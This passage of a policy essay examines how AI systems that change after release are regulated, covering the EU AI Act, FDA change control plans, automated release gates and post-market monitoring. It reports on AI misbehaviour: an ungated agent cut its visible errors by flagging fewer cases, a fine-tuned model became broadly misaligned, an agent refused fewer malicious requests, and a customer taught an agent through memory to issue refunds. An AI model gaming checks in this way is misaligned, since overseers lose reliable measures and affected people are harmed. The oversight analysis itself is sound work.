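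The Commission must also issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE described them as forthcoming, and they do not appear to have come out by early December. The amending regulation sets deadlines for some other guidance but not for these.

CERRE recommends combining general criteria with examples of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications, as existing guidance on medical-device software does. It also points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines the term almost identically. For software updates, the draft's test is whether a change introduces new ways to attack the product or alters the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission has since announced practical guidance on that law in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act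 implementation*.

CERRE also proposes that the guidelines list the layers at which a system can change: the model, the surrounding system with its prompts and tools, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. Its examples include fine-tuning, revised prompts and replaced filters, all of them deliberate changes. They do not include a memory that grows through ordinary use, so guidelines that followed the list closely would not tell the provider of the hiring tool how to treat the tool's saved notes.

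## Approving changes in advance

The AI Act exempts changes that a provider determined at the first assessment, but it gives few details of what an adequate plan contains. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed much more detailed rules. It proposed the idea for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA can now approve a change plan together with a device, and the provider may then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

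The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and that edition is current. The guidance is not binding, so a provider may propose another approach that satisfies the law. In a separate draft, the FDA proposes similar plans for medical devices generally.

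### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the provider intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few changes, each specific enough to test. A provider might retrain a model on more data of the same kind, accept images from additional cameras, or improve performance for patient groups underrepresented in the original data. The device must keep its intended use. The provider also states how often it will update the device, whether a person or the software will release each update, and whether every copy will change the same way.

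The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the provider will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The model's developers must have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. The provider sets the pass criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a new version fails, the provider must record the failure and withhold the update. The provider may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the planned change.

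Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, but it does not check each update before release. It relies on the provider to run the tests honestly and keep the records. Even so, someone outside the company has read the plan and could have rejected it. Under the AI Act, the provider of the hiring tool would both write and approve its own plan.

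### Changes outside the plan

A change can fall outside a plan because the plan does not list it or because the provider did not follow the protocol. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, a provider retrains a patient monitor to detect sudden deterioration more reliably and finds that the new model can also predict deterioration before it begins. The plan did not cover prediction, so the provider needs a new authorisation before it can advertise this ability, even though it is an improvement. In the second, the plan allows a provider to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the provider has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one in the protocol, so the update also needs a new authorisation.

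The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the reissued guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions. A provider that releases a significant change outside its plan generally breaks the law, and the authorities can seize the device or seek a court order. Amending the plan also usually requires a new application, so a provider cannot simply lower a threshold after an update fails to meet it.

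Other countries have less detailed versions of this system. *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* (von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn), written before the AI Act passed, explains that EU device rules certify AI in a fixed state and have no specific provisions for systems that keep learning. If retraining substantially changes a certified system, a notified body must review it. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes could reduce the number of these reviews, but the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

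South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act is a separate statute for digital medical technology, including AI that changes in use. According to Lee, Choi and colleagues, in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, it combines American and European elements. The authorities accept planned changes if the provider has set out in advance how it will validate them, as in the United States, and they require extensive documentation, as in the EU. Korea also has national insurance and safety databases that could help authorities check how a device performs across the population. The Act is still developing, and the authorities have yet to resolve some implementation problems.

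### One update released and another refused

Suppose a provider sells software that examines photographs of skin lesions and flags possible cancers. The numbers here are invented, but the rules follow the FDA's guidance. The provider has a hidden test set of 1,000 cancers and 4,000 harmless lesions. Its plan contains three rules:

- It retrains the model whenever clinics have supplied 5,000 new images with confirmed diagnoses.
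- It releases the new version only if the version is very likely to detect at least 90% of cancers, and if it raises no more false alarms than either the original or the version in use.
- It restores the previous version if the software detects fewer than 88% of confirmed cancers over any three months of use.

To apply the 90% floor, the provider calculates the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If the model detects a share $p$ of $n$ cancers, this is

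$$p - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, out of 1,000 | 920 | 925 | 910 |
| Lower end of the interval | 90.3% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| False alarms, out of 4,000 | 800 | 680 | 560 |
| Outcome | Authorised by the FDA | Released | Refused |

The provider can release the first update without contacting the FDA. It must reject the second, although that version detected 91% of the test cancers and raised the fewest false alarms. Some dermatologists might prefer the second version because it would spare many patients a biopsy, and the provider can still make that argument to the FDA in a new application.

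The rollback rule is harder to apply. Suppose that in the three months after the first update, clinics confirm 250 cancers, of which the software had flagged 215, or 86%, and the provider restores the original version. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that the software has cleared, so many missed cancers are never counted, and the true figure may be lower than 86%. The provider would need specialists to re-examine a sample of cleared lesions. Restoring the original also helps only if the update caused the decline. If the clinics had bought new cameras, the original might do just as badly.

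Lee and colleagues add that diagnoses can take a long time to confirm, and that reverting to an earlier version can be difficult in a hospital. Other systems may depend on the new version, and clinicians may have adapted to it.

### Automating the release decision

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns plans of this kind into software that makes the release decision. After each round of retraining, the software separately assesses whether the provider may release the new model and whether the model already in use is still safe.

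The researchers first tried it on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used public records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and reserved 4,067 of them as a fixed test set. The software applied these rules in order:

1. Reject the new model if its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it detects) is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if it is close to a safety limit, or if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
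3. Approve it with closer monitoring if the incoming data have shifted moderately, or if its fairness or explainability scores cause concern.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm sounds if the model in use performs badly on the newest data or if more than 90% of the 34 monitored features have shifted.

The software approved the initial model and the next five versions, which were trained on ordinary data and had sensitivities from 0.723 to 0.753. The researchers then designed five more rounds to produce the other outcomes.

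| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | Approved with monitoring | No |
| 7 | Ordinary | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 heavily distorted records | 0.697 | Approved | Yes |
| 9 | Ordinary | 0.824 | Approved | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Rejected | Yes |

Afdideh and colleagues report that the version approved in round 8 passed every check, but its approval contradicts the published rules. Its sensitivity of 0.697 was 0.026 below the first approved model's 0.723, so the software should have sent it for clinical review, as it did in round 7 after a smaller fall. The thresholds also leave a gap, because a shift in 80% of the features is too large to count as moderate but too small to trigger the alarm. Both faults look easy to fix, but an authority that read only the plan would have missed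 the first, so it should also test the release software on difficult cases.

Rejecting a model does not remove the data that spoiled it. In this experiment, the software added every batch to the training set, whether it approved or rejected the model. After round 10, corrupted records made up just over half of the set, and the next model would have trained on them too.

The second trial used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. The researchers scored how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines, from 0 to 1, using a fixed test set of 200 patients scanned after treatment. A new version had to score at least 0.676 and do no worse than the last released version. The software rejected the first two versions and approved the next five, the last of which scored 0.742. It then rejected five more, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

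Those last five versions had trained on growing numbers of pre-surgery scans. On new batches of these scans, their scores reached 0.931, compared with 0.892 for the last released version, although each batch contained different patients. If a hospital's patients had changed in the same way, this rule would have kept a model suited to its previous patients. Chance may also explain some of the rejections. Scores varied so much between patients that a 200-patient average has a standard error of about 0.02, roughly the gap between 0.742 and 0.723.

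### A gate for an agent that edits itself

In the medical examples, somebody can test a new model before releasing it. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may change between one task and the next. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes that such agents in lending be allowed to change only their "harness", which consists of their instructions, their use of tools and the way they combine standard checks. The model's weights stay fixed. Each change is then a difference between two texts, which a supervisor can read and the lender can reverse. Before a change takes effect, it must pass an automatic test, called a gate, that records the result.

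Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of one compliance check. The check flags a case if someone who owns at least 25% of a company has a name that matches an official list, adverse news reports or a register of politically exposed people. The supervisor then reinterprets the rule by raising the threshold, dropping some kinds of match, or counting ownership through a whole chain of companies. The old check now raises too many false alarms, so the agent has to adapt.

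The gate compares each proposed change with the current version on past cases. A person first writes the new rule as a program, which then relabels those cases automatically. Suppose the change aims to reduce false alarms. If it corrects $b$ of them and introduces $c$ new ones among $n$ cases that should be cleared, the improvement is $\hat g = (b-c)/n$. The gate admits the change if

$$\hat g - 1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}(\hat g)} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\text{correct answers that become wrong}}{\text{all answers that were correct}} \le 0.005.$$

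In one run, the agent proposed ignoring matches with official lists. Across 4,561 cases, this would have removed 287 false alarms and added four, a net improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong (12.9%), because the check would have cleared people it should have flagged. The gate rejected the change. It later accepted a new check that calculated ownership along the whole chain and made only 21 correct answers wrong.

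Across 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes. None of the admitted changes increased errors on a second set of past cases that the gate had not used. When Akhtyamov instead let the agent adopt any change that reduced the visible errors in recent cases, it adopted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. The simulated analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so the agent could eliminate most of its visible errors by flagging fewer cases.

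The table gives averages for ten runs in which the supervisor dropped some kinds of match. The last column shows how many more errors occurred during the adaptation period than if the lender had installed the correct check immediately.

| Response to the new rule | False alarms | Missed cases | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old check | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
| Let the agent change it without the gate | 2.0% | 79.7% | 940 |
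| Let the agent change it through the gate | 2.0% | 1.8% | 236 |
| Have a person install the correct check after 2,000 cases | 2.0% | 1.8% | 455 |

The experiment used no language model. The agent was simulated by a fixed rule with some random errors, and the proposals came from a random search through a prepared list. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the gate would handle instructions that a language model writes freely. Akhtyamov also acknowledges that finding no harmful changes is weak evidence, because both sets of past cases came from the same simulated stream.

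The gate sometimes rejected good changes. In the most severe version of the ownership-chain test, it rejected the correct check 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. Doubling the tolerance to 1% fixed this. The gate also depends on people to state the new rule correctly. When the past cases kept their old labels, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the correct one.

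Akhtyamov admits that the design has no way to monitor bias and that the data contain no protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity. This gap is serious because the 0.5% tolerance applies to all cases together. If a minority group accounted for 5% of the correct answers and all the new errors fell on that group, a tenth of its correct answers could become wrong and the change would still pass the gate.

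American banks have no federal template for an agent of this kind. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on managing model risk. According to Akhtyamov, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and the agencies have announced that they will request information about how banks use such AI.

### Where advance approval is harder

Advance approval suits discrete changes that the provider can list and test before release. Changes to the skin-lesion software meet all three conditions. Each version is a separate file, the plan names the one kind of change allowed, and every test image has a correct answer.

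Open-ended tasks often lack known correct answers to test against. A clinical agent might read a patient's history, request a scan and draft a report, and no single error rate covers all of this. Zhu and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy tests miss conversations over several turns, incomplete records and differences between hospitals' scanners. An approval gate can also detect problems only in what it measures. One that measured only performance would probably have approved the workflow that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse far fewer malicious requests.

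A provider can still plan narrower changes for such an agent. For example, it could allow the agent to revise its report template but not to gain access to prescriptions. The provider can then limit what the agent does without having to predict everything the agent will write.

Memory creates a separate version for each user. The FDA allows copies of a device to change in different ways if the provider describes the local conditions that justify this. That is manageable for a few dozen hospitals. If the hiring tool has forty customers, the provider could run 2,000 test applications through each copy every month, for a total of 80,000 rankings. But a copy's memory may change after the next task, and testing each copy is unrealistic for an assistant with millions of users.

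The provider could instead seek approval for limits on the memory, such as what the tool can save, how many notes it can retrieve at once and how long it keeps them. It could then test the worst memory those limits allow. For the hiring tool, this could be a memory filled entirely with praise for graduates of two universities. If the rankings remain acceptable, they are likely to remain so with more ordinary notes, though the provider should still test some real memories.

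Small permitted changes can also add up to a large one, like the monthly updates that gradually lowered the hiring tool's impact ratio. The FDA's comparison with the original device would reveal such a decline, as would the fixed reference in AEGIS if the software applied it correctly. Akhtyamov's gate compares each change only with the version in use. It admitted at most four changes in any run, so the total damage to correct answers could not exceed about 2%. With a change every week for a year, the limit would be about 26%, although each change would also have to produce an improvement elsewhere.

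Providers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are equivalent to a device already on sale. Under the 2022 law, if that older device has a change plan, the provider must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any planned changes. Otherwise, small updates to one device could gradually lower the standard for its competitors. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

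Comparing each update with the original still protects only the properties that the test measures. Ten updates could each keep the number of false alarms constant while moving more of them onto older patients. Lee and colleagues also criticise American plans for offering less structure for unplanned changes, such as a shift in the patient population. They consider these changes the most likely to create risk.

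### Locking the system

Some engineers would avoid these problems by locking the system. The provider freezes its weights, instructions, tools and memory until it has completed a new assessment. An investigator can then rerun an old case on the same version, and users cannot teach the system bad behaviour. Earlier test results also remain relevant as long as the system is used with similar people and data. Akhtyamov's simulation supports this caution, because keeping the outdated check caused fewer errors than letting the agent change it without the gate. Locking is probably the better choice where mistakes are severe, conditions are stable and nobody has a reliable test for updates.

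Locking a system does more harm when conditions change. In the same simulation, the locked check wrongly flagged 36.9% of the cases it should have cleared, and 46.3% when the supervisor dropped more kinds of match. Each false alarm could delay somebody's loan. Instacart's model lost a third of its accuracy in March 2020 although nobody had altered it. A locked system also keeps its known faults. If the provider of the hiring tool discovers that it ranks women too low, the fault affects more applicants with each week that a full reassessment takes.

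A company that rents its model may be unable to lock it. Akhtyamov lists changes by the model's supplier as a threat that the gate does not address, and recommends using fixed model versions, saving responses from outside tools and testing regularly with the same prompts.

Locking can also be temporary. The FDA describes a device that changes once a year or less as primarily "locked", even if it has a change plan. The provider of the hiring tool could freeze everything, including the saved notes, while an employer fills a job, and release tested updates only between vacancies. The same version would then rank everyone who applied for that job.

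## General-purpose models and who answers for later changes

The provider of a hiring tool can lock it between vacancies because it knows what the tool is for and which version it assessed. Many employers also give staff a general-purpose assistant, which can be used to summarise contracts or compare job applicants. Often nobody has assessed the assistant for any high-risk use, so there is no assessed version to compare later versions with.

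### Systems without a baseline

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment and no single intended purpose. If the supplier of such a system gives its chat assistant access to email, there is no initial assessment to compare the change with.

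Suppliers of the most capable models test them before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, they assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The results provide a baseline for those dangers, but they don't show whether the model treats men and women alike when ranking them.

For general-purpose systems, the AI Act relies mainly on changes of purpose. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* makes a deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

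- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

In CERRE's simplest example, a company licenses a chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the underlying model has not changed.

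The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The rule does not require this help if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

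The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make such exclusions harder to rely on. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that a broadly marketed general-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless the provider has consistently excluded them in all its documents. An exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough if the provider also advertises its assistant to recruiters. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

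If the Commission keeps this approach, some suppliers will have to assess their assistants for use in hiring, which would create the missing baseline. Others will exclude hiring everywhere, which would keep them outside the high-risk rules and release them from the duty to help. An employer that used one of these assistants for hiring anyway could become its provider without the documents needed for an assessment.

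### An assistant that drifts into hiring

CERRE also describes a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees without ever deciding to buy a hiring tool. Its personnel staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs, and others use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

Suppose a recruiter comes to rely more on an AI assistant. In January, the recruiter asks it for summaries of 200 CVs and reads the CVs too. In March, the recruiter asks for a table comparing the candidates, and by June reads only the ten CVs at the top of the table. The software and the contract have not changed, but the assistant now largely determines who gets an interview.

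The summaries produced in January may count as a preparatory task, which the Act allows a provider to classify as not high-risk. That classification is much harder to defend for the use in June. Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, it would make no difference that the recruiter has the final say.

It is less clear whether the employer has become the provider. Article 25 applies when somebody modifies the purpose that the original provider specified, and a recruiter who regularly uses the assistant for hiring does not change the original provider's instructions. On a narrow reading, the employer remains a deployer, and if the original provider has excluded hiring, nobody has to assess the assistant for that use. A broad reading would mean that a few employees could make their company a provider without its management knowing.

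CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. One of its examples is a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers themselves. A reasonable threshold would depend on how far the output determines the result for the applicant or student, not on which department uses the software. An employer could avoid much of the uncertainty by specifying in writing which recruitment tasks its staff may give the assistant.

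An AI agent's use can change even if no person, such as a recruiter, makes a habit of using it in a new way. CERRE considers a supplier that gives its general-purpose system planning abilities and access to outside tools. Once a company connects the system to its internal software, the system may take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose nobody chose.

For example, an employer might ask an agent to shorten customers' waiting times and give it access to staff records. The agent detects that some employees resolve complaints faster and begins to assign work based on each person's past performance. Assigning work based on individual behaviour is a listed high-risk use. But the supplier sold a general agent and the employer asked for shorter waits, so it is hard to identify anyone who modified the purpose. CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases and asks the Commission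 for guidance.

Permissions may be a better basis than purpose for deciding who is responsible. The employer gave the agent access to the staff records and could have withheld it. But the supplier probably knew more about what the agent might do with the records.

### How rules for the largest models deal with change

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, mainly concern catastrophic risks. They would not help a rejected applicant much, but they address changes to the underlying model more directly. The table compares three sets of rules.

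| Rules | What triggers a report or update | Who judges whether a change is material | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Release of a model; later, a material change in its capabilities or in the case for its safety | The provider | Underlying duties since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new model; every three months for risks from internal use; serious incidents | The developer, by criteria in its published safety framework | Since January 2026 |
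| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus registration every two years | The developer, by criteria in its published safety framework | From 1 January 2027 |

The Code is voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. According to the European Parliament, only harmonised standards can create a presumption of conformity, although the paper says that following the Code also creates one. A signatory may therefore still have to show that it meets the law.

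Under the Code, a provider must update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the provider gives it new tools or lets it use more computing power to answer. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the provider must also reassess the model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. These duties arise when the model changes rather than on fixed dates, which suits irregular updates, but they depend on the provider's judgement.

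The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for that judgement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating these roles may help someone inside the company challenge a colleague who calls a change minor, but it doesn't give the decision to anyone outside the company.

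The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material changes to it within 30 days. The framework must explain how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to require disclosure. Developers also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

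Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the audits are annual, a developer cannot postpone one by deciding that a change to its model is not material, but a model could still change many times between audits.

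### Changes that are minor one at a time

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, shows how a company could comply with the California and New York rules and still disclose very little. A developer assesses an internal system in January. Every day in February, it trains the system further, connects it to new tools and changes how staff use it. By March, the system may have very different capabilities, but none of the changes required disclosure if each was immaterial under the company's own criteria.

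Comparing each new version with the last one reported would show the total change, as it would for the hiring tool's small monthly updates. The laws let the developer judge each update separately instead.

The next quarterly report may not show the change either, because the laws require only summaries, not the underlying test results. Different teams can also adapt the same internal system, so a single assessment may cover several variants that no longer behave alike. The laws require an assessment before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but they do not define the word. If use grows gradually, it is hard to say when this duty begins.

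Kwon and Casper analyse the wording of the rules as of January 2026, but they do not show that any company has hidden a dangerous change in this way. A quarterly summary is also much more frequent than New York City's annual bias audit, and a separate report on every small update would overwhelm regulators. Requiring disclosure once the total change passes a set threshold seems better than requiring more reports, provided someone outside the company can check the measurements.

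### When users control what a model learns

Even an honest developer may be unable to report changes that result from customers' use of its model. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would separate knowledge of a model from control over it. AI laboratories are now a natural target for regulation because they understand their models and control how they behave. If models learned from use, customers would gain some of that control without the expertise.

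Wilf-Townsend imagines a model whose developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients.

The insurance agent caused the discrimination but probably did not know how to test for or prevent it. The developer had the expertise but did not control what the tool learned. The software company chose to adapt a general model for an industry with known risks of discrimination. Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of them should be liable.

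Oddly, Article 25 could make the insurance agent the provider, who must carry out a conformity assessment, if the tool's learning amounted to a substantial modification and the agent counted as having made it. If the software company had planned for the learning and described it in advance, there would be no substantial modification and the company would remain the provider. Customers therefore have a strong reason to ask whether their supplier's first assessment covered learning.

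Learning in use would also make rules based on training computation less effective. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a figure that covers only the training done before customers teach the model anything. If use can add capabilities, a model that started below the threshold may come to deserve more scrutiny than one that started above it.

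The EU has a similar threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Slaughter and May explain that a company that can't estimate the original figure may use a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

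Drastic changes in behaviour can require far less. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Suppose each example has 500 tokens and the model has 70 billion parameters. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{18}$$

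operations, about 26,000 times less than the lower of the two thresholds. A company that sold a hiring tool built on the modified model would still be the tool's provider. But it would not owe the separate duties of a model provider under this rule of thumb. Saving notes in an agent's memory involves no training at all, so it would never count.

Some lawyers prefer rules aimed at companies, because a company's testing and security practices affect all its models. Wilf-Townsend thinks models that keep learning in use would undermine these rules too, since the rules focus on how a developer behaves before its customers change the model. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the California and New York laws cover only large developers, so they may miss capable agents from smaller firms. The software company in the insurance example would probably be too small for these laws to cover.

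The argument is strongest for models that run on the customer's own computers. A developer that hosts every customer's version would keep much of its control, because it can limit what the versions learn, test them and restore earlier ones, though closer monitoring could intrude on customers' privacy. Continual learning in large language models has also been shown only in the laboratory so far. However, memory already gives users some control over how a model behaves, though less than continual learning would. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, one satisfied customer taught an agent to hand out refunds.

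### Dividing the responsibility

Suppliers could be required to notify customers of every change that might affect them. CERRE finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should inform each other. A company that modifies a system doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider. A notice duty would help most when a supplier replaces a model, because customers could then retest before the switch. But a supplier with thousands of customers cannot know which changes matter to a hiring tool, and it has nothing to announce when a tool changes because of its users' notes. Suppliers also do not always give the notice they promise, as Facchini found.

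Contracts can be more specific. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Since July 2026, it has expressly covered suppliers of AI models. For the hiring tool, the contract could guarantee a fixed model version, six months' notice of retirement and a test period with the replacement.

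A small software company may be unable to obtain such terms from a large AI developer. The Act allows the AI Office to publish template contract terms, but their use would be voluntary. CERRE adds that a supplier that has excluded high-risk uses might still have to help, because the provision on contracts makes no exception for such suppliers. The provision is also of no use in the case of the office assistant until somebody recognises that it has become a high-risk system.

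Stricter duties for deployers would put responsibility closer to where the system is used. An employer, unlike its supplier, can see that its recruiters have stopped reading most of the CVs. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must currently design systems for human oversight, but that deployers have no clear duty to implement the more complex measures providers recommend. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and must monitor it and suspend it if certain risks arise.

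Wilf-Townsend's point about expertise is a serious objection to giving deployers much more to do, and so is duplicated work. Suppose a good set of bias tests costs €40,000 to develop and €500 to run on each customer's copy. The total is €60,000 if the provider of the hiring tool develops the tests for its forty customers, but €1.62 million if every customer develops its own, and many of those tests will probably be worse.

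Finally, courts could make someone pay damages after harm occurs. This doesn't require predicting how a system will change, and it gives companies a reason to take precautions that regulators have not thought of. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users liable if they deliberately modify a model to break the law, but notes that some would be hard to detect or unable to pay.

Liability works badly when victims cannot tell that a system has harmed them. Suppose a fault costs rejected applicants €1 million in lost earnings, but they can prove only a twentieth of the loss. The company expects to pay €50,000, so it has no financial reason to spend €100,000 preventing the fault. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, although they can sue under other EU laws. With agents, a fault may also result from a combination of the model, an outside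 tool and the employer's settings, each controlled by a different company.

No single company can manage all these changes, so it makes more sense to divide responsibility by the kind of change. The model supplier should answer for unannounced changes to the model. The hiring tool's provider decides whether the tool may learn or save notes, and can test the effects for all its customers. The employer should answer for the documents it uploads and the tasks its recruiters give the system. In the insurance example, the software company would bear most of the responsibility, unless the insurance agent had ignored its instructions.

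### Regulators' capacity after release

Any such division of responsibility depends on authorities being able to find out what changed. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act relies largely on reports that providers make before release. A report may be accurate when an authority receives it but omit what an agent later learns to do. Providers must update their documents, but periodic updates may not be enough for an authority to follow an agent's behaviour.

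The authorities have extensive legal powers to demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. Their capacity to use these powers is more limited. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom did not work on enforcement. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended 200 people for implementing the Act, including 100 in the safety unit. METR, a private organisation that mainly evaluates the risks of agents built on frontier models, had 30 staff for that narrower task.

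Low pay makes the staff shortage harder to fix. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR offers $200,000 to $340,000. These comparisons are rough. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power to test the largest models. More staff would not help if nobody told them which systems had changed.

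Responsibility for enforcement is also divided. If one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises both. If a software company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. A single model update could therefore affect an assistant supervised by the AI Office and hiring tools supervised by several national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information authorities already collect. A national authority that had received one complaint about a hiring tool could then learn that others had received similar complaints since the same update.

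## Monitoring systems in use and renewing their certificates

An authority that pools complaints learns of a bad update only after it has harmed applicants and some of them have complained. The provider of the hiring tool could notice sooner through continuous auditing, which means measuring the tool repeatedly while employers use it. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem in which the auditor watches for violations of a stated limit using incomplete and noisy data. The limit might be a minimum impact ratio of 0.8.

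### A baseline that somebody can rerun

The provider first saves a snapshot of everything that produced the assessed behaviour: the model's dated name, the standing prompt, the list of tools, the memory and the settings. It also keeps a fixed set of test applications and the tool's decisions on them. Every later response carries a version identifier, a short code that the software computes from those components. Changing one word of the prompt changes the code, so an investigator can sort November's rankings by version and see whether the impact ratio fell when a new version replaced the old one.

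The provider doesn't hold the model's weights, so it can't compute the part of the code that identifies the model and has to rely on what the supplier reports. Memory is difficult to record because it may change after every task. Saving a full copy once a day and logging the changes in between would be enough to reconstruct the memory used for any ranking.

The assumptions behind the assessment also need versions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest this for vehicles and drones in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Each component would come with a written statement of the conditions under which it should work. For the hiring tool, the statement might record that the provider tested it on applicants for shop jobs. An employer could later start using the tool for other jobs, which the statement doesn't cover, without any change to the software.

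The provider also has to choose its measure before it sees the results, because a provider that can choose afterwards will usually find one that its system satisfies. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group.

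### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 72* will require providers of high-risk systems in the EU to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Commission's *Recital 155* describes monitoring as key to dealing with systems that continue to learn after sale.

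The article leaves most of the design to the provider. It doesn't mention version identifiers, test applications or statistical alarms, and it sets no frequency. The data "may be provided by deployers", but the provider has no obvious way to compel an employer to hand them over. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. The plan is still compulsory and forms part of the technical documentation, so an authority can compare what the provider promised with what it did.

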